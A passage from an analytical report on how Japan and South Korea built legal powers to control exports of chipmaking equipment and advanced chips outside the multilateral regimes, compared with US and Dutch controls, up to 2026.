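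By then parliament had already passed the 1987 amendment, which let the government require licences for goods under Article 48 and for technology under Article 25 in order to maintain international peace and security. This gave security controls on goods the explicit legal basis that the judges had found missing 18 years earlier. Parliament also raised the maximum prison sentence from three years to five, made attempted violations punishable and let MITI ban offenders from exporting for up to three years instead of one. MITI increased its export control staff from 40 to 103.

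Some in Japan called the law "An Amendment to Persuade the U.S.A.", and its immediate purpose was to enforce COCOM's list. But its wording was much broader, since the licensing power in Articles 25 and 48 depends on international peace and security, not on whether COCOM or any other regime has listed the item.

### How an item gets onto the Japanese list

Article 48 requires a licence for exporting certain goods to certain destinations, and Article 25 does the same for technology, such as design data and manufacturing know-how. Neither article lists the controlled items. The Cabinet and METI list them in three further layers of rules, which *Historical Background of Export Control Development in Selected Countries and Regions* calls "an extremely complicate web".

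The entry for high-performance processors, as set out in METI's *外為法の安全保障貿易管理に係る改正* (2025), shows how the layers fit together:

| Layer | Who adopts it | What it contributes to the processor entry |
|---|---|---|
| Act, Articles 25 and 48 | Parliament | The duty to get a licence |
| Cabinet order | The Cabinet | The category "integrated circuits" |
| Ministerial ordinance | METI | The threshold: a total processing performance of 6,000 or more |
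| Administrative notice | METI | The method for calculating that performance |

Under the notice, an exporter multiplies the chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. For a chip that performs 750 trillion 8-bit operations per second, the result is 750 × 8 = 6,000, which is exactly the threshold.

For goods, the Cabinet order is the *Export Trade Control Order* (1949), whose first appended table lists the controlled categories and the destinations for which they need a licence. A separate Cabinet order covers technology. METI can control a product in a listed category by adding its specifications to the ministerial ordinance. Adding a new category requires a change to the Cabinet order, which the whole Cabinet must approve. Parliament has to legislate only if the government wants a power that the act does not contain.

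In 2023 METI made the change through the ordinance, adding the 23 items to Article 6, which already covered electronics, and adjusting the notices. Controls on related technology followed almost automatically, because another article of the ordinance already covered the technology needed to design or manufacture anything in Article 6. METI had to add a reference only for software designed for using the machines.

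As in the Netherlands, parliament did not have to vote on the controls. METI published its draft for public comment and, unlike the Dutch ministry, did not have to comply with EU rules.

### Why Japan kept to the regime lists

For more than three decades, Japan enacted only export restrictions found in multilateral lists, although no provision of the Foreign Exchange Act required it to. *Japan's Latest Export Regulations on Semiconductors*, an article in the Global Trade and Customs Journal, describes the 2023 rules as a departure from this practice.

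One reason Japan relied on regime lists is probably the legal status of exporting. Nomos contrasts the United States, which treats exporting as a privilege, with Japan, which treats it as a fundamental right. Even after the 1987 reform, Article 47 still required officials to restrict exports as little as possible. If officials had to explain why a machine threatened international peace and security, they could point to a regime's decision. For an item that no regime had listed, METI would have had to make the case itself, against companies that could cite the constitution. The 1969 judgment no longer prevented such a control, but it had shown that a court might examine the reasons for one.

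Japanese governments also had little practice in proposing controls. Nomos calls Japan COCOM's "most conspicuous wallflower", a member that rarely took the lead even as its technology caught up with America's. In the major reform of 1987, officials responded to a breach of COCOM's rules with a new system designed to prevent another.

Industry had an interest in keeping the list short, because a control that Japan adopted alone would have put Japanese companies at an unfair disadvantage. One of CISTEC's early tasks was to watch how other COCOM members licensed exports, so that Japanese policy would not create such a disadvantage.

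Japan's official position had begun to shift before the American chip rules. In June 2021 a METI advisory committee on security trade control recommended closer cooperation with allies and like-minded countries. CISTEC later said the 23 items were probably the first step in carrying out that recommendation. METI was already considering controls outside the regimes when the United States applied pressure in 2022, as the Dutch government had been with its 2020 framework.

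### The dispute with South Korea

Japan had already tightened controls on a single country in 2019 by changing the type of licence exporters needed, without adding anything to its list.

An individual licence covers one transaction, while a bulk licence lets an exporter make repeated shipments without a new application each time. MITI introduced its first general bulk licence in 1990, after handling more than 320,000 applications for controlled goods in one year. An exporter with a bulk licence can deliver as soon as a customer orders. If METI withdraws that option, the exporter may have to wait weeks or months for a decision on the same sale.

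In July 2019 METI withdrew it for shipments of three materials to South Korea:

- hydrogen fluoride, which chipmakers use to etch and clean wafers
- resists, the light-sensitive coatings in which a lithography machine prints its pattern
- fluorinated polyimide, a film used in displays

All three were already on Japan's control list, so METI needed no new legal power or list entry. In August the Cabinet also removed South Korea from the group of trusted countries exempt from Japan's catch-all controls.

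The Japanese government cited a loss of trust and weaknesses in South Korean export controls. The South Korean government saw the measures as retaliation for court rulings that ordered Japanese companies to compensate Koreans for forced labour during the Second World War. Either way, Japan had shown that it could treat one country differently, even a democratic neighbour and fellow member of all four regimes.

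It also gave companies a reason to produce elsewhere. South Korean chipmakers looked for other suppliers, and Japan's Tokyo Ohka Kogyo began making advanced resists at its plant in South Korea. The US company DuPont announced that it would make EUV resists there too. Both had commercial reasons to be near Samsung and SK Hynix, so the restrictions were probably not the only cause. But a resist made in South Korea does not need a Japanese export licence to reach a South Korean factory. Officials who tighten export controls on goods therefore risk losing the production that gives them leverage, especially if a supplier can build a plant abroad within a few years.

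METI restored access to bulk licences for the three materials on 23 March 2023, according to its *Circular Notice on Partial Amendment to the Circular Notice* (2023). It again only had to amend administrative notices. South Korea returned to the group of trusted countries on 21 July, according to Nagasaki University's notice to its researchers, *METI announces amendment of Export Control Law* (2023). The controls on chipmaking equipment took effect two days later.

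### The 23 items

Yasutoshi Nishimura, the trade minister, announced the controls on 31 March 2023, two months after the understanding with the United States and the Netherlands. METI opened a public consultation on the draft the same day, issued the final ordinance on 23 May and brought it into force on 23 July. The Dutch government had announced its plans three weeks before Nishimura, but its order took effect more than five weeks after the Japanese one.

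The official reasons appear in METI's *「輸出貿易管理令別表第一及び外国為替令別表の規定に基づき貨物又は技術を定める省令の一部を改正する省令」等の改正の概要について* (2023), a summary of the amendment. METI wanted to prevent military use of the equipment in a worsening security environment. It described the controls as a supplement to the Wassenaar Arrangement and said it had taken account of recent controls in other countries concerned.

At his press conference, summarised in CISTEC's *半導体製造装置23品目の貨物等省令追加に関する省令改正案の概要* (2023), Nishimura argued that advanced chips could hinder international peace and security if armed forces used them. The act defines its licensing power in the same terms. He also said Japan would try to have the items added to the Wassenaar list. Asked whether the measure was aimed at China, he replied that it applied to all destinations and that Japan was not following the American rules of October 2022.

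His answer is only partly convincing. According to Jiji Press' *半導体規制、7月23日施行 対中輸出を念頭* (2023), the United States had called on Japan and the Netherlands to take steps similar to its own, and METI acknowledged that it had considered other countries' controls. The timing would be hard to explain without the American request. But METI wrote its own list, which differed considerably from the American one.

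The 23 items cover six steps in making a chip:

| Step | Number of items | What they include |
|---|---|---|
| Deposition | 11 | Machines that lay down cobalt, tungsten, ruthenium, silicon or insulating films, and machines that coat EUV masks |
| Lithography | 4 | Immersion DUV machines, EUV pellicles, machines that make pellicles, and machines that coat and develop wafers for EUV |
| Cleaning | 3 | Machines that remove impurities in a vacuum or prepare the surface for the next step |
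| Etching | 3 | Machines for three-dimensional structures, machines for fine, deep etching, and machines that etch with liquid chemicals |
| Annealing | 1 | Machines that use heat to remove gaps within thin films |
| Inspection | 1 | Machines that inspect EUV masks |

The immersion machines mattered most for the agreement with the Netherlands. ASML and the Japanese company Nikon hold an overwhelming share of the market, according to CSIS's *Key Differences Remain between U.S. and Japanese Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls*. If the Dutch government alone had restricted the machines, Chinese chipmakers could have bought them from Nikon.

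#### Licences by destination

The licence requirement applies to every country, according to CSIS's *Updated Japanese Export Controls on High-Performance Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, but the type of licence depends on the destination. Exporters can use a bulk licence for 42 countries and territories, namely Japan's fellow members of the Wassenaar Arrangement except Russia, plus Taiwan and Singapore. Nishimura said exports to about 160 others, including China, would need individual licences.

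The ordinance named no country, but the licensing rules treated most of Japan's large chipmaking customers differently from China. METI had used the same method against South Korea. The rules also reduced the burden on exporters, because a Japanese company with a bulk licence could keep supplying plants in Taiwan and South Korea without applying separately for each sale. The text of the Dutch order made no such distinction between destinations.

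The act would probably have allowed a narrower control. Article 48 refers to specified goods and specified destinations, so the Cabinet could have required licences only for exports to China. Japan therefore likely chose a neutral rule for the same reasons as the Dutch government.

Nishimura also denied that the measure was an export ban and expected its effect on Japanese companies to be limited. METI would look for a risk of military use and could approve a sale if it found none. The American rules started from a presumption of denial for plants owned by Chinese companies. In principle, a Chinese plant making chips for cars had a better chance of getting a listed machine from Japan than from the United States. The difference in practice depended on METI's decisions about individual applications.

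#### How the Japanese controls differ from the American ones

At the time, Japan's list of controlled equipment was longer than the one the United States had adopted in October 2022. According to CISTEC, the new US entry covered only deposition equipment. One Japanese item covered more than 95 per cent of that entry, and the other ten deposition items and the 12 items for other chipmaking steps went beyond it.

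But the United States also used a catch-all rule to control unlisted items bound for advanced Chinese chip plants. The Japanese ordinance had no such rule, so a Japanese company could still supply those plants with equipment that fell below the thresholds.

CSIS identifies three further differences:

- **Re-exports.** American controls continue to apply when a buyer sends an American machine on to another country. Japanese law has no such rule. METI can ask an exporter to report later transfers, but it cannot punish one that breaks the agreement.
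- **People.** American citizens need a licence to help an advanced Chinese chip plant. A Japanese engineer who lives abroad and works for such a plant does not. To change this, parliament would have to amend Article 25.
- **Investment.** Japanese companies can invest in most foreign industries and report it afterwards, within 20 days. Japan would need new legislation to screen investments in foreign chip plants for security reasons.

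The gap on re-exports long predates the chip dispute. Nomos reported around 1990 that Japan strongly opposed any country applying its law abroad, including American claims over goods in Japanese hands, and was unlikely ever to adopt such rules itself. Officials could add a machine to the list within four months, but matching the American controls on people or investment would have required a vote in parliament. Rules on re-exports would also have meant giving up a position Japan had defended for decades.

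### The 2024 review and the controls of that September

The 2023 controls responded to one urgent request, but in April 2024 METI's advisory committee turned this exception into a policy. Its interim report set out four approaches to working with like-minded countries. CISTEC's *「貨物等省令」の一部改正案等に対する意見募集について（速報）改訂版* (2024) connects two of them with the controls METI proposed two days after the report.

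Under one approach, Japan and its partners would control an item early, once the technical discussion in a regime was mature, instead of waiting for every member to agree. The regime's experts would still examine the item, but a member such as Russia could not veto the control. Under the other approach, the countries that possess a technology would coordinate their controls without relying on the regimes, according to how serious and urgent the risk was. This second approach fits the chipmaking equipment that Japan controlled in 2023.

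METI issued the resulting ordinance on 8 July 2024, and it took effect on 8 September. According to METI's *外為法の安全保障貿易管理に係る省令等改正* (2024), it added:

- chips designed to work at extremely low temperatures
- quantum computers
- scanning electron microscopes for photographing chips, and the related software
- technology for making chips with gate-all-around transistors

Germany put closely matching items on its national list that same July. METI had told the public in April that several countries had already taken similar steps, so companies would compete on fair terms. Japan was no longer acting alone, which removed one of the main Japanese objections to controls outside the regimes.

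The ordinance also revised the thresholds or other details for seven of the 23 items, including immersion lithography machines. METI said it wanted a level playing field with other countries' controls. The revision took effect one day after the Netherlands extended its controls to older immersion machines, so the two governments very likely coordinated the dates.

The process took less than five months from the draft. Japan could move faster than the EU because one ministry wrote the technical entries and put them into force. The EU did not list many of the same items until November 2025.

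### The changes of 2025 and 2026

In December 2024 the United States exempted Japan from its new controls on foreign-made chipmaking tools. METI published its next drafts on 31 January 2025. CISTEC's *２０２４年度定例のリスト改正等を含むパブリックコメントが開始* (2025) divides them into two packages, one adding more items to the control list and the other reforming the catch-all controls.

The list changes took effect on 28 May 2025. This time the government amended the two Cabinet orders as well as the ordinance. METI's *外国為替令及び輸出貿易管理令等（重要・新興品目等）の改正の概要について* (2025) presented Japan as a responsible holder of technology acting in coordination with other countries. It said that some of the changes followed agreements in Wassenaar and other regimes, which implies that others did not. Two years earlier, METI had treated the addition of non-regime items as a special measure, but it now handled them in the same package as its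 routine updates.

#### Wider catch-all controls

Japan had introduced a limited catch-all control in 1996 and a full one for weapons of mass destruction in 2002. Its rules for conventional weapons were weaker. For most countries not under a UN arms embargo, exporters needed a licence only if METI told them to apply for one.

The new rules, which took effect in October 2025, require exporters of certain goods to check for themselves whether the buyer will use them for conventional weapons or has a record of developing such weapons. METI also extended its published list of foreign organisations of concern to cover conventional weapons. It can now intervene if a buyer might divert goods through a trusted country.

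Unlike a listing on the American Entity List, a listing on Japan's list of foreign users does not by itself amount to a presumption of denial. The exporter answers a set of questions about the sale, and needs a licence unless the answers make clear that the buyer will not use the goods for weapons. This leaves much of the judgement to companies, and their comments on the draft, which METI published, show that some expected this to be difficult. One company asked what to do if it knew that its product would go into chipmaking equipment but not what the chips were for. It also asked whether a Chinese customer's military supplier certificates would trigger the licence requirement.

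The same company understood that the new checks did not cover chipmaking and inspection machines, and asked whether a robot built into such a machine was also exempt. If its reading was correct, the reform did little to restrict older chipmaking equipment. For machines below the list thresholds, METI would still have to identify a worrying sale and tell the exporter to apply for a license.

#### Controls on the chips themselves

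Japan's list now covers advanced chips as well as the equipment to make them. METI revised the wording of the processor entry, effective 14 February 2026, and its notice mentions graphics processors and other chips used for AI. The same amendment added circuit boards and other devices containing large chips that buyers can reprogram after the sale, along with the technology to design and manufacture them.

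## South Korea's Foreign Trade Act and its 2024 amendment

Until 2024, South Korea's Foreign Trade Act tied the national list of controlled items to the international regimes. Dutch and Japanese ministers could add chipmaking equipment to their lists by themselves, but the South Korean trade ministry needed the National Assembly to change the Act first. The amended Act, which took effect in August 2024, lets the ministry list an item that many regime members want to control, even if Russia or another member blocks a decision. Even before the amendment, the ministry could restrict some unlisted goods through the Act's catch-all licence, as it did for exports to Russia in 2022.

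### The 1987 agreement with the United States

South Korea did not belong to COCOM. Lee (2013), in *South Korea's Export Control System*, explains that the committee at first had little interest in the country. After the Korean War, South Korea exported mostly farm products, fish and minerals, and had no wish to trade with the communist bloc. By the late 1980s, its companies could make computers with 16-bit processors, which COCOM controlled, and its government was looking for new markets in China, Eastern Europe and the Soviet Union. American officials feared that South Korean sales would weaken the embargo, and asked the government to follow COCOM's guidelines as a non-member.

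South Korea and the United States signed a memorandum on 11 September 1987. South Korea promised to prevent unauthorised transfers of goods and technical data to communist countries, and in return the United States gave it preferential treatment in licensing.

South Korea was slow to carry out its side of the agreement. It issued a decree in 1987 on import certificates, which assure a foreign government that goods will go to the stated buyer, but did not start using them until 1990. In December 1992 the National Assembly amended the Foreign Trade Act so that the minister could require permits for "strategic items", the South Korean term for listed weapons and dual-use items.

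By then the Soviet Union had collapsed, and American officials worried that South Korea would lose interest in export controls. But the South Korean government wanted to keep sensitive goods away from North Korea and from former communist countries that still dealt with the North. South Korea joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 1995, the Wassenaar Arrangement and the Australia Group in 1996, and the Missile Technology Control Regime in 2001.

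The government also saw the regimes' rules as a way to protect its exporters. Regime members tell one another about the sales they refuse, and officials feared that a company named in such a notice would lose foreign business. But when the ministry surveyed 80 executives of leading trading companies during a review that began in 2003, only three or four knew what a strategic item was. In 2007 the ministry set up an institute to tell exporters whether their products were on the list.

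### How Article 19 tied the list to the regimes

The Foreign Trade Act mainly promotes trade. Its purpose under Article 1 is the growth of the national economy, and Article 3 allows the government to restrict trade only as far as necessary. The controls on strategic items begin in Article 19. According to the English text of the Republic of Korea's *Foreign Trade Act* (2016), the minister designated the items that needed a licence for the sake of international peace and national security, but had to do so "in accordance with the principles of the international export control system". A presidential decree determined what that system included.

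The ministry publishes the list in a Public Notice after consulting other ministries. Lee counts 15 amendments to the notice between 2004 and February 2013, most of which copied changes to the four regimes' lists. The third character of each item's five-character control number shows which regime the item comes from. The ministry could therefore change its list as easily as Japan's METI, but only to follow the regimes' lists.

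The wording was open to some interpretation because it referred to the regimes' principles, not their lists. By 2013 the South Korean list included two items that no regime had listed, the SARS coronavirus and the agent that causes mad cow disease. The ministry could perhaps have defended a control on chipmaking equipment in the same way. But the two biological agents had almost no commercial market, while a control on chipmaking equipment would have affected large companies with good reason to challenge it.

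Those companies could also have relied on the constitution. Article 37 allows the state to restrict people's freedoms only by statute and only where necessary, according to *경제안보 관련 법률들의 헌법적 근거와 한계* (2026), an article published by the South Korean Ministry of Justice on the constitutional limits of economic security laws. A ministry that went beyond the grounds in Article 19 of the Foreign Trade Act would have been restricting trade without clear statutory authority. The Tokyo District Court had faulted the Japanese government for doing so in a 1969 ruling.

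The ministry had more freedom over how it treated different countries. It placed countries that belonged to all four regimes in a favoured group, whose buyers had to supply fewer documents. In August 2019, weeks after Japan tightened its controls on exports to South Korea, the ministry announced that it would move Japan into a new, less favoured tier. It would require five documents instead of three and take up to 15 days instead of five to review an application, according to CISTEC's Japanese translation of the announcement.

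### The 2022 controls on Russia

The catch-all licence in South Korean law is the "situational" licence. Under the 2016 text, exporters needed one for an unlisted item if it had a high potential for use in weapons of mass destruction or the missiles that carry them, and they knew or suspected that the buyer intended such a use. The National Assembly extended the rule to conventional weapons in 2020.

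The Act listed twelve warning signs, such as a buyer refusing to have a machine installed or asking for an unusual delivery route. It also allowed the minister to announce further cases "due to any change in international situations".

The ministry could use this catch-all control much like a list. By 2013 its notice named 21 combinations of an unlisted item and a destination that required a licence even if the exporter suspected nothing. For example, a fume hood (a ventilated laboratory cabinet) more than 2.5 metres wide needed a licence if it was going to Syria.

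After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the ministry used the same method on a much larger scale. The United States had just extended its foreign direct product rule to Russia but exempted countries that adopted similar controls. South Korea joined the exempted countries in March. Its controls have grown from 57 items in 2022 to 1,402, according to Yoon & Yang's *Key Considerations for Exporters Amid Heightened Enforcement of Strategic Item Controls* (2026).

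Much of this growth came in 2024. The ministry added 682 items in February, including construction machinery, rechargeable batteries, machine tools and aircraft parts, according to Chambers' *Sanctions 2025* (2025). In September it added another 243, including sensors and parts for optical devices. The full list applied to Russia and Belarus.

The government therefore did not need the 2024 amendment to control non-regime items or to single out a country. It could probably have published a similar list of chipmaking machines for China. But it would have had to argue that those machines had a high potential for use in weapons, which is harder to show for sales to a chip plant than for sales to a country at war. It would also have had to add China, one of its largest trading partners, to a list that named only a few countries, such as Syria, Iran and Russia.

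Article 5 of the Act also allowed the minister to restrict or ban exports if there was a war in a partner country or if South Korea had to carry out treaty duties to maintain peace and security, but neither condition applied to chip exports to China.

The ministry had no way to put a non-regime item on the ordinary list of strategic items, as the Netherlands and Japan had done in 2023. Such an entry names no country and does not require the ministry to link the item to a particular weapons programme.

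### The amendment of 2024

The National Assembly passed the amendment on 25 January 2024. The amendment kept the multilateral regimes as a basis for designating strategic items and added another, which Asia Business Daily's *'Jeollyakmuljam Gwalliwon → Muyeok Anbo Gwalliwon' Change* translates as "multilateral export control cooperation equivalent thereto".

The amendment also strengthened enforcement. Officials may now inspect how exporters have classified their own products, and companies face penalties for breaking licence conditions or ignoring an order to stop a shipment. The amendment renamed the institute that classifies products for exporters and gave it the additional task of helping the government form trade security policy.

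It took more than a year from the vote in the National Assembly to the first new items on the list:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 25 January 2024 | The National Assembly passes the amendment |
| 20 February 2024 | The government promulgates it |
| 21 August 2024 | The amended Act takes effect |
| 8 October 2024 | The government amends the decree that implements the Act |
| 6 December 2024 | The ministry announces a draft with 21 new items |
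| 28 February 2025 | The ministry publishes the final list |

Japan's METI took less than four months in 2023 to announce its 23 items and bring them into force. South Korea was slower mainly because it had to change a statute and a decree before it could change its list, steps it will not have to repeat for later items. South Korea's ministry finalized the list less than three months after publishing the draft in December 2024.

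### What the Korean text allows

Lawyers have read the amendment in two ways. Chambers wrote in its 2025 guide that the amended decree gives South Korea a legal basis for "unilateral export control measures independently of international regimes". The Act's wording suggests a narrower power, since "multilateral" cooperation requires other countries. On this reading, South Korea may follow a group of states smaller than a regime but may not act alone.

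The Korean text of the decree supports the narrower reading. Article 32 defines the cooperation that counts, in a new item 8 that the Ministry of Justice article quotes. The definition has two elements:

- Members of a regime must have discussed the proposed control there.
- "다수의 회원국", meaning many member states, must have adopted the control or supported it.

A control would fail the first test if nobody had raised it in a regime, even if several allies had already adopted it, and it would fail the second if only South Korea wanted it. The guide is right only in that South Korea no longer has to wait for a regime to decide.

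The word "다수" in the definition can mean a large number or a majority, so the decree does not settle how many countries are enough. A majority of Wassenaar's 42 members would be 22. Every EU member state except Cyprus belongs to Wassenaar, and these 26 countries could form a majority by themselves. Most items that the EU has added to Annex I since 2025 should therefore pass even the majority test, provided Wassenaar's members had discussed them.

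The definition also says the cooperation takes place "by such means as" adopting or supporting a control. The government could argue that this wording covers other kinds of cooperation, perhaps including a private agreement among a few countries, but it would still have to show that it was cooperating with someone.

Under this definition, South Korea could not easily have joined the understanding that the United States, Japan and the Netherlands reached in January 2023. Three countries are hardly "many", and the Dutch government was still only planning to propose its controls at Wassenaar. Japan's policy since April 2024 allows such coordination outside the regimes, but the South Korean decree does not clearly provide for it.

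The guide also seems to misdate the decree's amendment. It gives July 2024, but the official table of contents from the Ministry of Trade, Industry and Energy (2024) records no amendment that month, only one on 8 October, seven weeks after the Act took effect. The Korean title of Article 32 in this table is "International Export Control Regimes, etc.", but the official English translation omits the "etc.", so a reader of the English version could easily miss that the article covers more than the regimes.

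The constitution may limit how far the ministry can use its new power. Article 126 forbids the state to control the management of private companies except by statute and in cases of urgent need for defence or the national economy. The Ministry of Justice article argues that a dual-use control under item 8 would probably be unconstitutional if it left a private company practically unable to operate. The argument would matter most for a complete ban on an important product. A licence requirement that let most sales go ahead would be much easier to defend.

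### The items listed since 2025

The 21 items of February 2025 included quantum computers, cooling systems for extremely low temperatures and 3D printing technology. Asia Business Daily's *Export controls on 21 advanced technologies and items including quantum computers* reports that when the ministry announced the draft, it said it had chosen the items based on discussions within the regimes and that many countries already had similar controls. These two reasons are almost exactly the two tests in the decree. Global Trade Alert's *Republic of Korea* identifies the final measure as notice 2025-20.

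The Chambers guide says that the regimes cover the 21 items and that South Korea had not yet designated anything independently. The first claim cannot be right for all 21, because they include quantum computers, which Wassenaar had not agreed to list. The February notice was very probably the first use of the new power.

#### Chips and chipmaking equipment

By July 2026 South Korea also controlled chips and chipmaking equipment that no regime had listed. On 13 July the ministry proposed to renumber and extend the entries for these items, according to BKL's *Key Implications of the Proposed Amendments to the Public Notice* (2026). The ministry cited both the regimes and comparable multilateral cooperation as reasons for the changes, and expected them to take effect on 1 September.

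The third character of a control number helps identify where the entry comes from. It is 0 in the Wassenaar entry for lithography machines, 3B001.f.1. It was 9 in the South Korean entries for AI chips and additional chipmaking equipment, and the ministry proposed changing it to 5. One proposed entry, 3B501.f, expressly covers lithography equipment that 3B001.f.1 leaves out, presumably immersion DUV machines.

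The ministry also proposed to add:

- machines that grow crystalline layers of silicon or silicon-germanium
- EUV pellicles
- machines that deposit material one layer of atoms at a time
- machines that deposit cobalt, tungsten or ruthenium
- machines that fill gaps narrower than 25 nanometres with insulating material
- machines that carry out several deposition steps without exposing the wafer to air

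Most of these have been on the Dutch or Japanese list since 2023, so South Korea was about three years behind its allies. Amending the Act explains part of the delay, but not the time between February 2025, when the ministry first used its new power, and July 2026. The decree required support from many countries, and the EU did not list much of this equipment until November 2025. The ministry may also have been in no hurry to restrict sales by South Korean companies.

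The lithography entry matters even though the Netherlands and Japan dominate the market for these machines. South Korean chipmakers own many of them, and the new entry would require a licence to sell a used one to China or move it to a plant there.

The existing entry for AI chips covers a chip only if it has a total processing performance of at least 6,000 and can exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The proposal drops the data-rate condition, so a chip with a performance of 6,000 that exchanges data at only 400 gigabytes per second would need a licence for the first time. Japan uses the same performance threshold.

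None of the changes that BKL describes applies to high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits next to the processor in AI systems. Samsung and SK Hynix are among its few producers, and the United States has controlled it since December 2024. South Korea had used its new power to bring its list closer to its allies' lists on equipment and processors, but apparently not on the advanced chips in which its companies lead.

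#### Enforcement

A longer list takes more work to enforce. The customs service set up a special trade security task force in February 2025 and a permanent investigation division a year later. Yoon & Yang reports that the service detected illegal exports of strategic items worth 243 billion won between January and May 2026, and that some exporters were found in violation because their products had only recently been added to the list.

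Exporting a strategic item without a licence can lead to five years in prison, or seven if the exporter intended to spread weapons. But even large cases often end in a fine or a suspended sentence, according to Yulchon's *Illegal Export of Strategic Items* (2026), which questions whether such sentences are enough to deter companies.

### National core technologies

South Korea protects its most valuable industrial technology through laws administered outside the Foreign Trade Act, and has never relied on the multilateral regimes to do so. These laws require companies to report or obtain approval for many transfers of technology abroad.

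The first, the industrial technology protection act of 2006, covers "national core technologies", meaning those with high economic value or growth potential whose leakage could seriously harm national security and the economy. A later law on advanced strategic industries, including chips, displays, batteries and biotechnology, adds stricter rules for the technologies designated under it.

| | Strategic items | National core technologies | National advanced strategic technologies |
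|---|---|---|---|
| What the law covers | Goods, software and technology | Technology | Technology |
| Basis for designation | The regimes or equivalent cooperation | Risk to national security and the economy | Importance to a strategic industry |
| What the exporter must do | Get a licence | Get approval if the state helped to fund the research, otherwise report the transfer in advance | Get approval in every case |

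Unlike the American chip controls, these laws are mainly meant to stop foreign competitors from acquiring South Korean know-how, whether or not it has a military use. A transfer may still need both a licence under the Foreign Trade Act and approval under one of the technology laws, for example when a chipmaker wants to send a listed manufacturing process to a plant in China.

The approval system also applies when foreigners buy a company that holds a core technology. Since July 2025 the ministry has been able to tell companies to apply for a ruling on whether they hold one, according to the law firm Shin & Kim's *개정 산업기술보호법 시행령의 주요 내용 및 시사점* (2025). Before that, a company that did not apply might escape the rules by not knowing, or claiming not to know, that they covered its technology.

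South Korea's technology laws allowed it to stop a company from sending an advanced memory process to China long before it could add a chipmaking machine to its control list without a multilateral regime listing it first. But those laws do not control the sale of machines or finished chips, which the American rules of October 2022 also restricted.

The Foreign Trade Act's rule on technology covers more than Japan's. In the 2016 text, an "export" of listed technology can include a transfer from a South Korean national to a foreigner in another country. A South Korean engineer who works for a Chinese chipmaker may therefore need a licence to share such technology there. The rule is narrower than the American one on US persons because it applies only to listed technology, not to every kind of help for an advanced plant.

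### Samsung and SK Hynix in China

The South Korean government has a stronger reason for caution than the Dutch or Japanese governments, because the country's two largest chipmakers manufacture in China. Samsung makes NAND memory in Xi'an. SK Hynix makes DRAM in Wuxi and NAND in Dalian, in a plant it took over from Intel. Both companies have invested billions of dollars in these plants and cannot easily move production elsewhere.

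Memory plants need new machines regularly to stay competitive. The US rules of October 2022 restricted sales of these machines to plants in China, even foreign-owned ones. Samsung and SK Hynix avoided serious disruption only because the US government gave them one-year authorisations to keep buying equipment. It made the authorisations indefinite in October 2023, but withdrew them at the end of 2025 and approved supplies for 2026 alone, so the companies again depend on annual US decisions.

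This gives Seoul reasons both to follow the American controls and to resist them. Seoul may find it harder to obtain approvals for Samsung and SK Hynix if it refuses to cooperate, but China could retaliate against plants on its territory if Seoul adopts strict controls of its own. Such controls would also require South Korean suppliers to get a licence from their own government before sending listed equipment to either company in China.

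Even under a control that covers every destination, the ministry can license equipment for a South Korean plant in China and refuse it to a Chinese competitor, much as the American rules treated the two kinds of owner differently. But the companies would still have to apply, wait for decisions and accept the risk that the policy might change.

The same concern affects the rules on technology. South Korean companies often send technology to their own subsidiaries and factories abroad, so the Ministry of Justice article advises against extending the rules on secret patents from defence inventions to national core technologies. It argues that this could harm the companies more than it helps them.

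American rules affect far more companies than the two chipmakers. More than 60 per cent of South Korean companies were considering changes to their supply chains to comply with US trade sanctions, according to an April 2025 report by the Korea International Trade Association, cited by Chambers. On 28 April 2026, the trade ministry held its first "trade security dialogue" with companies in chips, AI and quantum technology. The ministry wanted to consider their concerns in international negotiations and in its own policy, according to the newspaper Electronic Times' *美·中 반도체 수출통제…정부, 기업과 첫 무역안보 대화* (2026). Eleven weeks later, the ministry proposed its new controls on chipmaking equipment.

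## Why allied controls came later and narrower than US ones

Japan's controls on chipmaking equipment took effect more than nine months after the American rules of October 2022, and the Dutch order almost eleven months after. Neither government copied the American restrictions on named companies or on help from engineers. One explanation is that allied laws gave governments little power beyond the regime lists. Another is that governments had the power but lacked the will or staff to use it. The governments describe their narrower controls as a policy choice.

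### What each government can control

In March 2025, Allen and Goldston compared American and allied export control powers. They found that individual allies could add chips and chipmaking equipment to their own control lists, but none had a real counterpart to the foreign direct product rule or the Entity List. The table updates the comparison to November 2026 with later changes in EU, Japanese and South Korean law.

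| Power | United States | EU as a whole | Netherlands | Germany | Japan | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List items outside the regimes | Yes | Since 2025, if all members agree | Yes | Yes | Yes | Since 2024, if many regime members support it |
| Limit a rule to one country | Yes, including China | Only through sanctions | Allowed, not used for chips | Used for Pakistan and others, not China | Allowed, not used for the 23 items | Used for Russia, not China |
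| Require licences for named buyers | Yes, the Entity List | Only through sanctions | Only through sanctions | Only through sanctions | Organisations linked to weapons | Only parties under UN sanctions |
| Control unlisted items for uses other than weapons | Yes, in advanced chip plants | Surveillance items, and items on another member's list | EU rules only | EU rules, plus orders against single transactions | No | No |
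| Control services | Yes, for advanced chip plants | Help with listed items for weapons-related uses | Also help with unlisted items for weapons of mass destruction | EU rule only | Weapons of mass destruction | Weapons of mass destruction |
| Control foreign-made goods | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |

Some of these entries were different in March 2025. The EU had not yet added any blocked Wassenaar proposals to its common list. Japan's list of foreign organisations did not yet cover makers of conventional weapons. South Korea had published its first non-regime items only days earlier, and Allen and Goldston still counted it among the countries that had not restricted advanced chip technology outside the regimes.

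The allies also had more power to single out a country than the comparison suggested. Germany's own list has entries for single countries, such as Pakistan, that do not depend on sanctions. German officials told Allen and Goldston that Germany had to use sanctions to single out a country, but they may have been describing how their government handles advanced technology rather than everything the law permits.

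The differences in the lower half of the table matter most to companies. An American toolmaker needs a licence to sell even an ordinary machine to a Chinese firm on the Entity List. A Japanese or Dutch competitor may not need one under its own country's law if the machine is unlisted and has no link to weapons. The United States can close part of this gap with the foreign direct product rule.

### The case that allied law was too narrow

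In June 2023, Kevin Wolf and Emily Weinstein argued in *Authority for Plurilateral Controls and a Multilateral Export Control Regime Are Needed* that most allied governments could do little more than control the items the multilateral regimes had identified. Wolf ran US dual-use export controls as an assistant secretary of commerce from 2010 to 2017, and Weinstein studied technology competition with China at Georgetown University.

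They traced this to the 1990s, when governments wrote export control laws to stop the spread of weapons. They wrote that such laws generally let a government control unlisted items based on the destination country, buyer or use only when the case involves weapons of mass destruction or an arms embargo. The multilateral regimes could not fill this gap because Russia had a veto and their mandates did not cover a country that used commercial technology to modernise its armed forces.

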